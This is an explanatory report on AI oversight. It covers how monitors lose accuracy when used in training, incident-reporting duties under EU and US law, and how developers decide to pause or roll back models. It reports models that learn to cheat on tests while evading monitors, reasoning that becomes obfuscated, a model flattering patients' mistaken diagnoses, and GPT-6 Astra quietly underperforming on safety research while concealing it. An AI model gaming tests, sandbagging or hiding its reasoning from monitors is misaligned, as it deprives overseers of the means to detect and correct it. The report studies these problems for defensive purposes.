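A serious incident can make a company overcorrect. In control theory, a controller that reacts strongly to delayed feedback tends to overshoot, like someone who keeps turning up the heat in a shower while waiting for the hot water. After missing an incident, a safety team might lower its alert threshold so far that the number of alarms triples. Reviewers might then fall behind, leading managers to raise the threshold above its old level a few weeks later to clear the backlog.

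Chance makes this harder to notice. If a company has two serious faults a month on average, it will have five or more in about one month in 19 just by chance. If managers respond by changing the threshold, the next month will probably be better anyway, and they will credit the change. This argument rests on control theory and probability, not on measurements at AI companies.

A company can guard against overcorrection by giving every emergency change a review date and by measuring recall and false alarms on planted cases before and after the change. In the meantime, it can restrict what the agent may do, which reduces the danger without overloading the reviewers. The agent is less useful while the restrictions last, and managers may have to explain why they have not yet changed the monitor that missed the incident.

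### When the signal becomes a training target

If a monitor catches an agent cheating on its tests, an obvious response is to penalise the agent during training whenever the monitor flags it. Training then favours any change that lowers the monitor's score, whether the agent behaves better or misbehaves in ways the monitor fails to recognise. The score can therefore improve while becoming a less reliable measure of safety, much as users' approval did in the GPT-4o episode.

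In *hacktrace* (2026), researchers trained a small model on programming problems and used a simple monitor's scores to penalize cheating. At first, the monitor had a 96% chance of rating a random case of cheating as more suspicious than a random honest answer. By the end, that chance had fallen to 14%, far worse than guessing. The model was then cheating in 46% of the answers that passed the tests, and the monitor gave low scores to 339 of these 344 cases. A team that watched only this monitor would have thought the problem was solved. A different kind of detector, not used in training, still flagged 96% of the cheating.

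A second monitor can become less accurate even when it is held back from training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model against a language model acting as judge. The judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. All four judges were language models with the same instructions, so they probably shared weaknesses.

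Wong and colleagues also found that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how useful it would be during training. They simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made mistakes at random. These did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes leave no pattern for the model to learn.

A monitor can become less reliable even if it is never used in training. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a monitor with access to a model's written reasoning was very good at catching cheating. OpenAI warned developers against penalising the reasoning and proposed training only on the model's final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) showed that even this can make the reasoning less informative, because rewarding safe-looking answers also affects the reasoning that precedes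 them. A badly designed reward can do similar damage even when no monitor is involved in training. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models learned to exploit such rewards, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the cases on average.

Many of these experiments used small models, but tests of the most advanced ones support the same conclusion. For *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight of AI could weaken. By December, the UK AI Security Institute had tested unreleased models and tracked several of the properties that monitoring depends on. Many were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

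### How much separation is enough?

Researchers disagree about whether developers may use monitoring results in training. Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest position in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model reached it or on the technique they use to inspect that process. Otherwise, he says, they lose their way of detecting misbehavior. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended a milder norm in January 2026, that developers should prefer, other things being equal, not to train written reasoning to "look nice".

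One argument for using monitors in training is that every training reward is an imperfect stand-in for what developers want. If developers can reward answers that look good to a judge, it is not obvious why they should not use monitors too. Ignoring good evidence of misbehaviour also leaves it uncorrected. Wong and colleagues got some encouraging results with this approach. In a medical chat experiment, a model had learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses. Training with a better judge, a more sensitive threshold and easier questions reduced this to the level of a model that had never had an incentive to agree, with no loss of performance.

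A third approach is to train the model to be easier to monitor without using any monitor's verdicts. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its answer. For a question x, the model produces n pairs of reasoning z and answer o. The reward for pair i is:

(1 / length of oᵢ) × [log P(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log of the average of P(oᵢ | x, zₖ) over all n pieces of reasoning]

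The reward is high if the answer is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from other attempts. Generic reasoning that would fit any answer gets no reward.

Anwar and colleagues applied this to a model whose reasoning had become so uninformative that a monitor caught only 1.4% of its cheating. Afterwards the monitor caught 54.5%, but its false positive rate rose from 2.9% to 20.1%. When the researchers also limited how far the model's answers could change for a given piece of reasoning, the monitor caught 37.4%, with a false positive rate of 3.9%. The model also cheated much less often. This repair is promising, though the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) instead uses one monitor's verdicts to reward models and three other monitors to check the results. The scores of those three generally improved.

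Much of the disagreement comes down to what a developer will have left to check the result with. Even a company that never puts a monitor's score into a reward puts some pressure on the monitor whenever it acts on the results:

| Use of the monitoring results | Pressure on the signal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise flagged behaviour in training | Strongest | The signal may stop working, and similar signals with it |
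| Remove flagged examples from training | Weaker | Undetected examples stay in and still teach the behaviour |
| Choose the model version with the fewest flags | Weaker still, but builds up with each choice | The chosen version looks safer than it is |
| Only measure, and never use the results to change the model | None directly | The developer gives up a way to fix what it finds |

The third use is easy to overlook. If ten versions of a model are equally safe and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average. A developer who releases that version and quotes its score will overstate its safety, even if they never trained on the monitor.

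It therefore seems reasonable to use some signals for training and hold others back, provided that the held-back signals work differently enough to have different weaknesses. Evidence from Wong and colleagues suggests that using the same kind of judge under another name would not be enough. Holding signals back means the developer can't use some of its best evidence to improve the system. The developer also has to replace these signals from time to time, because every decision based on them makes them less independent.

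The separation also has to hold in practice, and two leading developers have accidentally broken it. OpenAI discovered that programs scoring some of its models during training could see the models' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, this affected 1.5% of training attempts. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the same mistake affected 8% of training episodes for three Anthropic models. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood attributes the repeated errors to weak procedures, but notes that Anthropic's safety case at the time did not rely much on the models' reasoning.

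OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have done much damage, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed. The scores had barely depended on whether the scoring program had access to the reasoning, and a general measure of how well monitors could read the models had stayed fairly steady. But neither test would detect the loss of rare remarks. If a model had mentioned a worrying aim in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall, training could have removed those remarks without changing the general measure. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed evidence of this kind at roughly 3%. OpenAI found the mistake with a system it had built to scan training runs for it automatically. Other developers could build one too, though they would have another monitor to maintain.

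## How does information from users, customers and incidents reach developers and governments?

OpenAI could scan its own training runs for grading mistakes because it held every record. Once a model is used outside the company that developed it, many organisations hold the records. A bank may run the model inside its own software, a cloud company may host it for thousands of customers, and anyone may download a model that its developer has published. A person whose job application was rejected by the model may not know the model exists.

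Information about a problem has to pass between organisations that each have reasons to withhold it. Users complain, customers report faults, laws require companies to notify officials, and researchers and employees sometimes report problems voluntarily.

### Who can see what

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, separate the company that develops a model from the host that runs it on its servers and the company that builds an application with it. OpenAI does all three for ChatGPT. But Microsoft hosts a model from the French developer Mistral on its Azure cloud, and Duolingo built a language-learning application on OpenAI's GPT-4. What the developer sees depends on the arrangement:

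| How people reach the model | What the developer can see | Who can see more |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own application | Conversations, ratings and account histories | Users, who know what happened next |
| A customer's application that calls the developer's servers | Requests and replies, often without their purpose | The customer |
| The same, under terms that forbid the developer to keep data | Traffic as it passes, with no record to search later | The customer, if it keeps logs |
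| Another company's cloud | Whatever the host and customer agree to pass on | The host and the customer |
| A downloaded model on a private machine | Nothing | Whoever runs it |

Under no-retention terms, an automated classifier can still block a request immediately, but investigators cannot review old conversations, as Anthropic did with its own test records. Open-weight models, which users can download because the developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, are even harder to monitor. A cloud company at least processes the traffic when users run these models on rented servers. Stein and colleagues point out that when users run them on their own machines, the hosts are many and small, and it would be hard to collect data from them at scale.

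Even a company with plenty of data can have gaps in what it knows. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops could not see what outside applications did with the company's data, and that others did not know which AI services their staff were using on personal accounts. Rao and colleagues also cite research on two legal obstacles to sharing an agent's activity logs: the logs may contain personal data that a company can't pass on without consent, and the company may have promised its business customers privacy.

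Problems are harder to notice when reports are scattered across deployers. Suppose a model update causes a serious error in 1 of every 10,000 sessions, and 200 deployers each run 1,000 sessions a day. Together they have 20 errors a day, but each deployer has only about one every ten days and would probably put it down to bad luck. Someone who received all the reports would notice the problem within a day or two. Even if only one deployer in ten reported its errors, that person would get two reports a day, which is enough to raise suspicion if the usual number is close to zero.

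### Three kinds of information

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the information outsiders need into three kinds. Model integration information shows which organisations and industries have built a model into their products. Application usage information shows what people do with those products. Impact and incident information covers harm, near misses and wider effects on society.

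Different organisations hold different kinds of information about a deployed AI system. Hosts usually know who their customers are, and application builders know how people use the application. The effects often appear among people who aren't users, such as job applicants. An applicant can describe their own rejection but can't compare it with many others.

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should link data on integration, use and incidents. For example, forty complaints of discrimination by CV-screening software represent a much higher rate if the software screened 10,000 applicants than if it screened 10 million, so an official needs figures on use to interpret the complaints. If integration data then showed that most large employers used software built on the same model, the same bias could be shutting the same people out of many jobs at once, and no employer could discover this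 from its own records.

Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could request as a first step. Hosts could report the number of users, the total volume of use, its breakdown by industry and region, and the minutes of downtime per month. Application builders could report the purposes of requests and how often the application can use tools such as a web browser. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that some of these figures are coarse and that a survey might measure the number of users just as well.

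### Privacy and trade secrets

Governments could learn far more by reading conversations, but they would also learn a lot about people's private lives that they have no good reason to know. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of chats limits political freedom, especially where governments are becoming more authoritarian. They mention arguments for limiting usage monitoring to businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. That limit seems sensible, since an agent's work matching invoices to payments reveals much less about anyone than a person's questions to a chatbot about a symptom.

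Removing names does not always protect people. Rao and colleagues cite research on identifiers for AI agents, which would let investigators trace an agent's actions. Even if an identifier revealed nothing about the user, the times and details in an incident report could let a third party work out who the user was.

Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. Competitors could use figures on AI use in each industry to find gaps in the market, and someone could use a detailed account of an incident to repeat it. Stein and colleagues accept both points, but note that some publication could encourage competition and that commercial interests have conflicted with public safety where governments promised companies full confidentiality.

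Other industries have found workable compromises. For example, payment companies regularly give Britain's Office for National Statistics anonymised data, which it uses to follow the economy. An equivalent for AI would need only totals, which are most of what an official needs to turn complaints into rates. The content of conversations matters mainly for investigating particular incidents, and a government could require a specific reason for access and limit who may read them.

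### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act contains the fullest set of reporting duties, which apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Such systems include AI used in recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. A software firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's model is normally the tool's provider.

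Reporting starts with the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think using it as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

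The six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short to investigate some harms. An employer that reviews its hiring once a year might discover in December that the software had treated older applicants unfairly since January. If it had kept the logs for only six months, it could no longer use them to examine what happened in the spring.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to run a monitoring system throughout the product's life and to actively collect and analyse performance data, including on interactions with other AI systems where relevant. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this is meant to let providers improve their designs and correct problems in time. But the article refers only to data that deployers "may" provide. A hospital must report a serious incident, but its duty to report a gradual loss of accuracy that has not yet hurt anyone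 depends on vaguer wording in Article 26, which has deployers inform providers "where relevant". A provider that wants regular accuracy figures should require them in its contract with the deployer.

Reports then go from the provider to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows at most 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of a serious incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If the period starts when the deployer becomes aware, a hospital that takes six days to tell the provider about a death leaves the provider four days to report. The provider may send an incomplete report first to save time. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that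 could hide the cause.

Almost none of this is binding yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules in July 2026. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, Article 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Articles 72 and 73 were not postponed and have formally applied since 2 August 2026.

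However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The Commission told EU governments, in slides on its original proposal circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, and that duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on the classification have no practical effect until then. The Commission's example was a different article, but the same reasoning applies to incident reporting. Article 73 will therefore be law in December 2026, but no one will have to comply with it yet.

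Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before the December 2027 date comes under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they are not modified.

It can be hard to tell when a system has changed that much. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of software that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it on new hospital data for about a month, while the hospital's engineers make changes that the provider does not oversee. Its accuracy holds steady, yet many doctors think it has become a different system. The provider has also sold licences to twelve institutions in the same country. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test of its own for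 whether two installations count as the same system. Without one, the other institutions cannot easily tell whether a fault found at the first hospital concerns them.

Public authorities are also still preparing to receive this information. In summer 2026, several member states had still not appointed the authorities that would supervise AI systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The Commission had also not published its final guidance on Article 73, which the Act required by August 2025. Its guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers will need it.

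### Where the reports go, and what comes back

The Omnibus also divided the reports between the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and national authorities. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers of these systems will report serious incidents to the AI Office rather than to national authorities.

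This makes sense for a chatbot used in 27 countries, but it could split the evidence about a single model. If the model gave dangerous advice both in its developer's own high-risk product and in another company's hospital tool, one report would go to the AI Office and the other to a national authority, and someone would have to combine them. The AI Office must also pass on what it receives to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a company represented in Ireland harmed someone in Portugal, the AI Office would send the information to Ireland. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission is the most likely place for someone to see the whole pattern.

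The law is much less specific about information going back to deployers and providers. An authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a report, but Article 73 does not require it to tell the deployer what it concluded or to warn the providers of similar systems. A separate article, which is among the postponed rules, will require providers that correct a faulty system to inform its deployers.

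The Omnibus does require an answer in one case. A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision of breaking the rules can ask the Office to look into it. Within four months, the Office must either say that it will act or explain why it won't. If it acts, it must keep the authority informed of major developments and the outcome. Four months is a long time for a system that updates every few weeks, but the authority can learn from the Office's responses which kinds of evidence are worth sending. Users and deployers have no equivalent right under Article 73.

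The amended Act also improves the flow of information to companies that build on other companies' products. When a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must generally disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a use. The chemical manufacturer failed to give Shell this kind of warning. This disclosure duty, too, takes effect only when the high-risk rules apply.

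### Reports about the most capable models

Separate duties for the models themselves are already in force. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters because a company that expects its report to be used against it has a reason to decide that an incident isn't reportable.

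The EU's code of practice for these models sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Developers that sign it promise a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as theft of the model, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. They must send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They also agree to look for incidents in news coverage, research and incident databases, and to tell customers and users how to report them. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's reporting form, published in November 2025, follows the code. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but the duty in Article 55 applies to developers whether or not they sign.

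Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office must also give the public a way to report incidents. From 2027 it will publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports, which is the only information about them that the law guarantees to outsiders.

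SB 53 covers a narrow range of events. A critical safety incident is one in which unauthorised access to a model or loss of control over it causes death or injury, a catastrophic risk materialises, or a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The developer initially decides whether that last condition applies, which could be hard. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse safety research. The model plainly concealed what it was doing, but it is debatable whether this increased catastrophic risk.

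From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

| Channel | Who reports to whom | Time limit | What must come back | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer to provider, then authorities | Immediately after a serious incident | Nothing specified | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
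| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider to a national authority or the AI Office | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the widest harm | Nothing specified, though the authority must act within 7 days | No practical effect yet |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Developer to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | Nothing specified | In force |
| SB 53 | Developer to California | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | In force |
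| RAISE Act | Developer to New York | 72 hours | Yearly report by the state | From January 2027 |

All five channels concern severe harm or specially regulated uses. The invented shop's agent could make hundreds of unauthorised purchases without triggering any of them, because shopping is not on the EU's high-risk list and the purchases would cause no deaths. The developer of the underlying model will learn of such ordinary harm only if the shop reports it, and the shop may prefer to refund its customers quietly.

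### What medical devices show

Medical regulators have much longer experience with compulsory reports. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, normally within 30 days. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports on AI-enabled devices that the FDA allowed onto the market between 2010 and 2023.

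Researchers found fewer than 1,000 reports for roughly 950 devices. More than 90% of the reports concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose monitor, and most devices had no reports.

Some device errors are easier to notice than others, so the counts don't establish that the other devices were safe or that those two were especially dangerous. A patient can check a strange glucose reading with a second meter, and a laboratory can repeat a test. But when software that reads scans overlooks a faint tumour, the doctor may never find out, or may discover the tumour a year later and not connect it with the software. The database also lacks reliable figures on how often people use each device, so nobody can turn the counts into rates.

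The form is also a problem because it covers a particular event, in which a device malfunctioned or someone came to harm. Babic and colleagues identify several AI problems that do not fit this format. Patients may come to differ from those in the training data. The relationship between a measurement and the illness may change, for instance after a new treatment arrives. The software may also give very different answers for two nearly identical patients. These problems may not be visible in a single case. A doctor could fill in the form perfectly for every patient harmed without recording that the software's accuracy had fallen from 94% to 88% over two years.

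An AI incident form could avoid some of this by asking for the model version, the date of the last update, the number of sessions in which the same fault could have occurred, and whether the reporter had seen similar cases. These questions would add little work, but they would not help with harm that nobody notices. To detect that harm, a regulator needs regular measurements, which Article 72 leaves to the provider and its contracts.

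Reporting has worked better in other settings. Stein and colleagues cite evidence that accident investigation by transport safety boards sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries, and that incident reports in health care work best when they lead to standard corrective actions. Crashes are hard to overlook, and investigators can usually recover the wreckage. Many AI failures are harder to notice, like a missed tumour. The transport evidence is therefore a good reason to investigate severe AI incidents thoroughly, but a weaker reason to expect reports to reveal gradual failures.

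### Databases and outside researchers

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents but have no legal power to demand them. Rao and colleagues mention the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the OECD and a tracker at MIT. These are public and have helped researchers classify the ways AI causes harm. Each uses its own criteria, however, so adding up their totals would be meaningless. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that the databases depend heavily on news coverage. They will probably include a chatbot that insults a celebrity, but may miss one that gives slightly wrong benefit advice to thousands of people.

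People who find a fault often don't know where to report it. One participant was unsure where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security weakness, and Rao and colleagues cite research that identifies the lack of a central reporting body as a gap. Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin cheaply by collecting evidence of harm from public sources, and later consider an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm. An ombudsman would particularly help people who never used the system, since they have no account or "report" button. The AI Act lets anyone complain to an authority about a suspected breach, but people can do so only if they know that AI was involved.

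Academics can find patterns that individual complainants cannot, if they can get data. Some have collected conversations that users agreed to donate, which resolves most concerns about consent. But donors are unlikely to be typical. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud, or to discuss thoughts of suicide, has good reason not to share the transcript, so donated data are better for studying everyday use than for studying the cases that most worry safety teams.

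Voluntary arrangements between companies and governments are quick to set up and easy to change, but they have a similar weakness. Stein and colleagues note that they depend on goodwill, and the companies that provide the most information may not be the ones a government most needs to hear from.

### Employees and evaluators

Employees can report things that outsiders would not know to ask about. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they disclose a serious danger to California's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. It does not extend this protection to disclosures made to independent evaluators such as METR. The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern. These updates address the lack of follow-up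 that Carlucci and colleagues found in developers' public documents.

The importance of that omission became clearer on 9 October 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had co-written the scenario that Mylius used for the hazard analysis described earlier. The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

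OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

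It is unclear from the public accounts who is right. A developer has legitimate secrets and cannot let each employee decide which to share, but an evaluator learns little from staff who pass on only what management has approved. Both descriptions of the events could be partly true if the researchers broke a rule while doing work the company had asked them to do.

The effect on other employees is the same whatever the answer. Someone who now finds a weakness in the monitoring, and is unsure whether they may tell an evaluator, has a strong reason to say nothing. It would be difficult to measure how many people have stayed silent for this reason, since a fall in the number of concerns raised could also mean there were fewer problems.

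Companies can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing with evaluators beforehand which subjects staff may discuss freely, which need permission, who must answer a request and by when, and whom an employee can turn to if the request is refused. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo settles part of this by having OpenAI authorise the employees whom Apollo interviews. This gives those employees some protection from being blamed later for a conversation the company approved. Employees whom OpenAI does not authorise have to find another way to share what they know, and SB 53 protects only disclosures to officials or within the company.

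## Who decides what to do when monitoring shows a problem?

An employee's warning or a deployer's incident report leads to a repair only if someone who receives it can order one. In her 2026 paper, Leveson adds three ordinary management principles to the control loop. A controller needs a responsibility, such as keeping unauthorised purchases below a limit, and the authority to take control actions to meet it. It must also be accountable to someone above it. That accountability depends at least partly on feedback, because the person above has to learn what the controller did.

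The invented shop would fail to act on a warning if any of these were missing. If nobody is responsible for consent, the engineers who maintain the agent may treat the complaints as a payments problem. The payments team may feel responsible but have no authority to suspend purchasing. The agent team may have both the responsibility and the authority, but if no manager ever asks how it handled the last alert, it can leave purchasing on through a busy sales week without having to explain why.

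Leveson's example is the Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 people in 2005. Company audits had identified serious risks there, and earlier incidents had given further warning, but managers did not intervene. Another monitor would only have added to the warnings they ignored. Every assessment of the refinery's culture found that it discouraged staff from reporting safety problems. Leveson attributes the explosion partly to responsibility and authority that were spread too thinly, and to a lack of leadership from the parent company.

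### Warnings that nobody acts on

Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of a generic AI developer includes several scenarios in which the controller receives correct feedback but still fails to act, so better monitoring would not help. Three of these scenarios can lead to the same unsafe control action, in which safety staff do not stop an agent that is producing harmful output.

The first is procedural delay, in which the controller correctly sees that it must act, but the company takes so long to decide that the action no longer works. Suppose an engineer needs three signatures to suspend an agent. If each signatory has a 90% chance of answering within an hour, the engineer has a 73% chance of getting all three within the hour. At night, when each might have only a 50% chance of answering, the chance of getting all three falls to about 13%. A company can shorten the delay by letting one person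 order a temporary stop and asking for the signatures afterwards.

Incentives can also discourage action. A controller may know which action is safe but expect taking it to hurt them, either personally or through their organisation. An engineer who halts an expensive training run over a false alarm has to explain the lost time, but nobody will ask about it if the engineer waits and the run continues.

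When several controllers share responsibility, each may assume another is handling the problem and pay less attention. Sending the alert to more people can make this worse. The usual remedy is to name one person for each shift, with a deputy who takes over automatically if that person does not answer within a few minutes. The person on duty also needs the authority to act on the alert, or they will have to wake someone who has it.

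### From a warning to a halt

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) draws on incident response in cybersecurity to describe what developers could do about a dangerous model after its release, besides leaving it alone or shutting it down. It recommends that developers keep control over access to their models, maintain a team that prepares these corrections, and agree with downstream users beforehand that the developer may apply them. This approach does not work for models that people can download, because the developer cannot enforce restrictions on someone else's machine.

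The table below lists the main responses from mild to severe. Developers publish little about who may order each one, so the second column is mostly a suggestion. The timings for named cases are real.

| Response | Who could order it | How fast | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users or staff | Any safety reviewer | Minutes | Small at first, but people learn to ignore repeated warnings |
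| Filter outputs or change the model's standing instructions | An automated monitor for a single action, the engineer on call for a wider change | Seconds for one action, hours for a new instruction | Legitimate requests fail |
| Limit a feature or some users | The safety team, or a deployer in its own product | Minutes for one account, ten days for the network that Anthropic mapped in 2025 | Customers lose something they pay for |
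| Roll back to an earlier version | The engineer on call, who then informs the release manager | About 24 hours for GPT-4o | Improvements disappear and old faults return |
| Withdraw the model | An executive | Hours or days, depending on who relies on it | Deployers' products stop working |
| Halt training or internal use | A monitor or engineer for one job, senior leaders for all training | At most 35 seconds for one OpenAI research job | Lost research time, and rivals gain ground |

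The order is approximate. Suspending one feature for an hour is milder than rolling back a model that thousands of companies have built on. Carlucci and colleagues also list the hazard that such dependencies can grow until nobody can safely roll back or shut down the system. A developer can make withdrawal less disruptive by keeping a weaker, trusted model or a manual procedure ready as a fallback.

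False alarms cause further problems. Carlucci and colleagues describe how an unnecessary intervention can damage trust between controllers, making staff less likely to order the next one or comply with it. Interrupting an agent halfway through a task can also do damage, for instance if the agent has deleted the old version of a file but not yet written the new one.

The cost of a response should determine how much evidence it needs. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the cost of acting. A controller should act when:

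p × H > C, which is the same as p > C / H

In an invented example, pausing one agent's job costs $2,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm if the alarm is real, so the pause is worthwhile if the chance of that exceeds 0.2%. Halting all training costs $200 million and would prevent $2 billion of harm, so the chance must exceed 10%. An alarm with a 7% chance of being real therefore justifies pausing the job but not halting all training. Nobody can estimate the harm from a catastrophe well, but the comparison explains why a company might let a monitor or a junior engineer order a small, reversible stop and reserve the largest decisions for people who can gather more evidence.

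Under this rule, an engineer who paused jobs only on alarms with a 0.2% chance of being real would be wrong 499 times out of 500, and the company would still roughly break even. If managers misjudge the engineer by counting each of those pauses as an error, the engineer will soon start to wait for better evidence.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement?

A company can decide in advance what evidence will trigger a response, or it can judge each case when it arises. Leveson and Thomas recommend deciding in advance for leading indicators. A written threshold also lets an auditor check whether the company did what it promised.

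OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for a model's capabilities. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest security requirements to Astra, then unreleased, with only preliminary evidence that the model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. That was sensible, because staff would otherwise have run the model under weaker safeguards while they argued about the measurement. But even with a threshold set in advance, people still had to judge how much evidence was enough.

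The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable in a competitive market, but it weakens the main advantage of setting requirements early, which is meant to keep commercial pressure from affecting the decision.

When companies rely on judgement instead of a set threshold, they can reach opposite conclusions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had argued in a risk report that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. METR's review later supported Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but not its reliance on safeguards. Both companies could have been right, since their models and incidents differed, but outsiders had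 no good way to tell without a shared standard.

OpenAI also relied on judgement when it delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its researchers raised concerns. It had overruled similar unease in the GPT-4o episode a year earlier. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. Jain did not say how far below the bar the model was or what would bring it up to standard.

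The two approaches work best together. A threshold can set a default action and a deadline, and a named person can override the default if they write down why. OpenAI's August rule is roughly like this. Staff must pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### Who decides at the leading developers

Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. The group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it then assesses the remaining risk and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decision.

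In Leveson's terms, the advisory group has the responsibility to assess the risk, the leadership has the authority, and the board committee is supposed to provide accountability. The leadership also answers for revenue, which is normal in business but makes the committee important. The committee can do its job only if someone tells it promptly when the leadership has rejected the group's advice.

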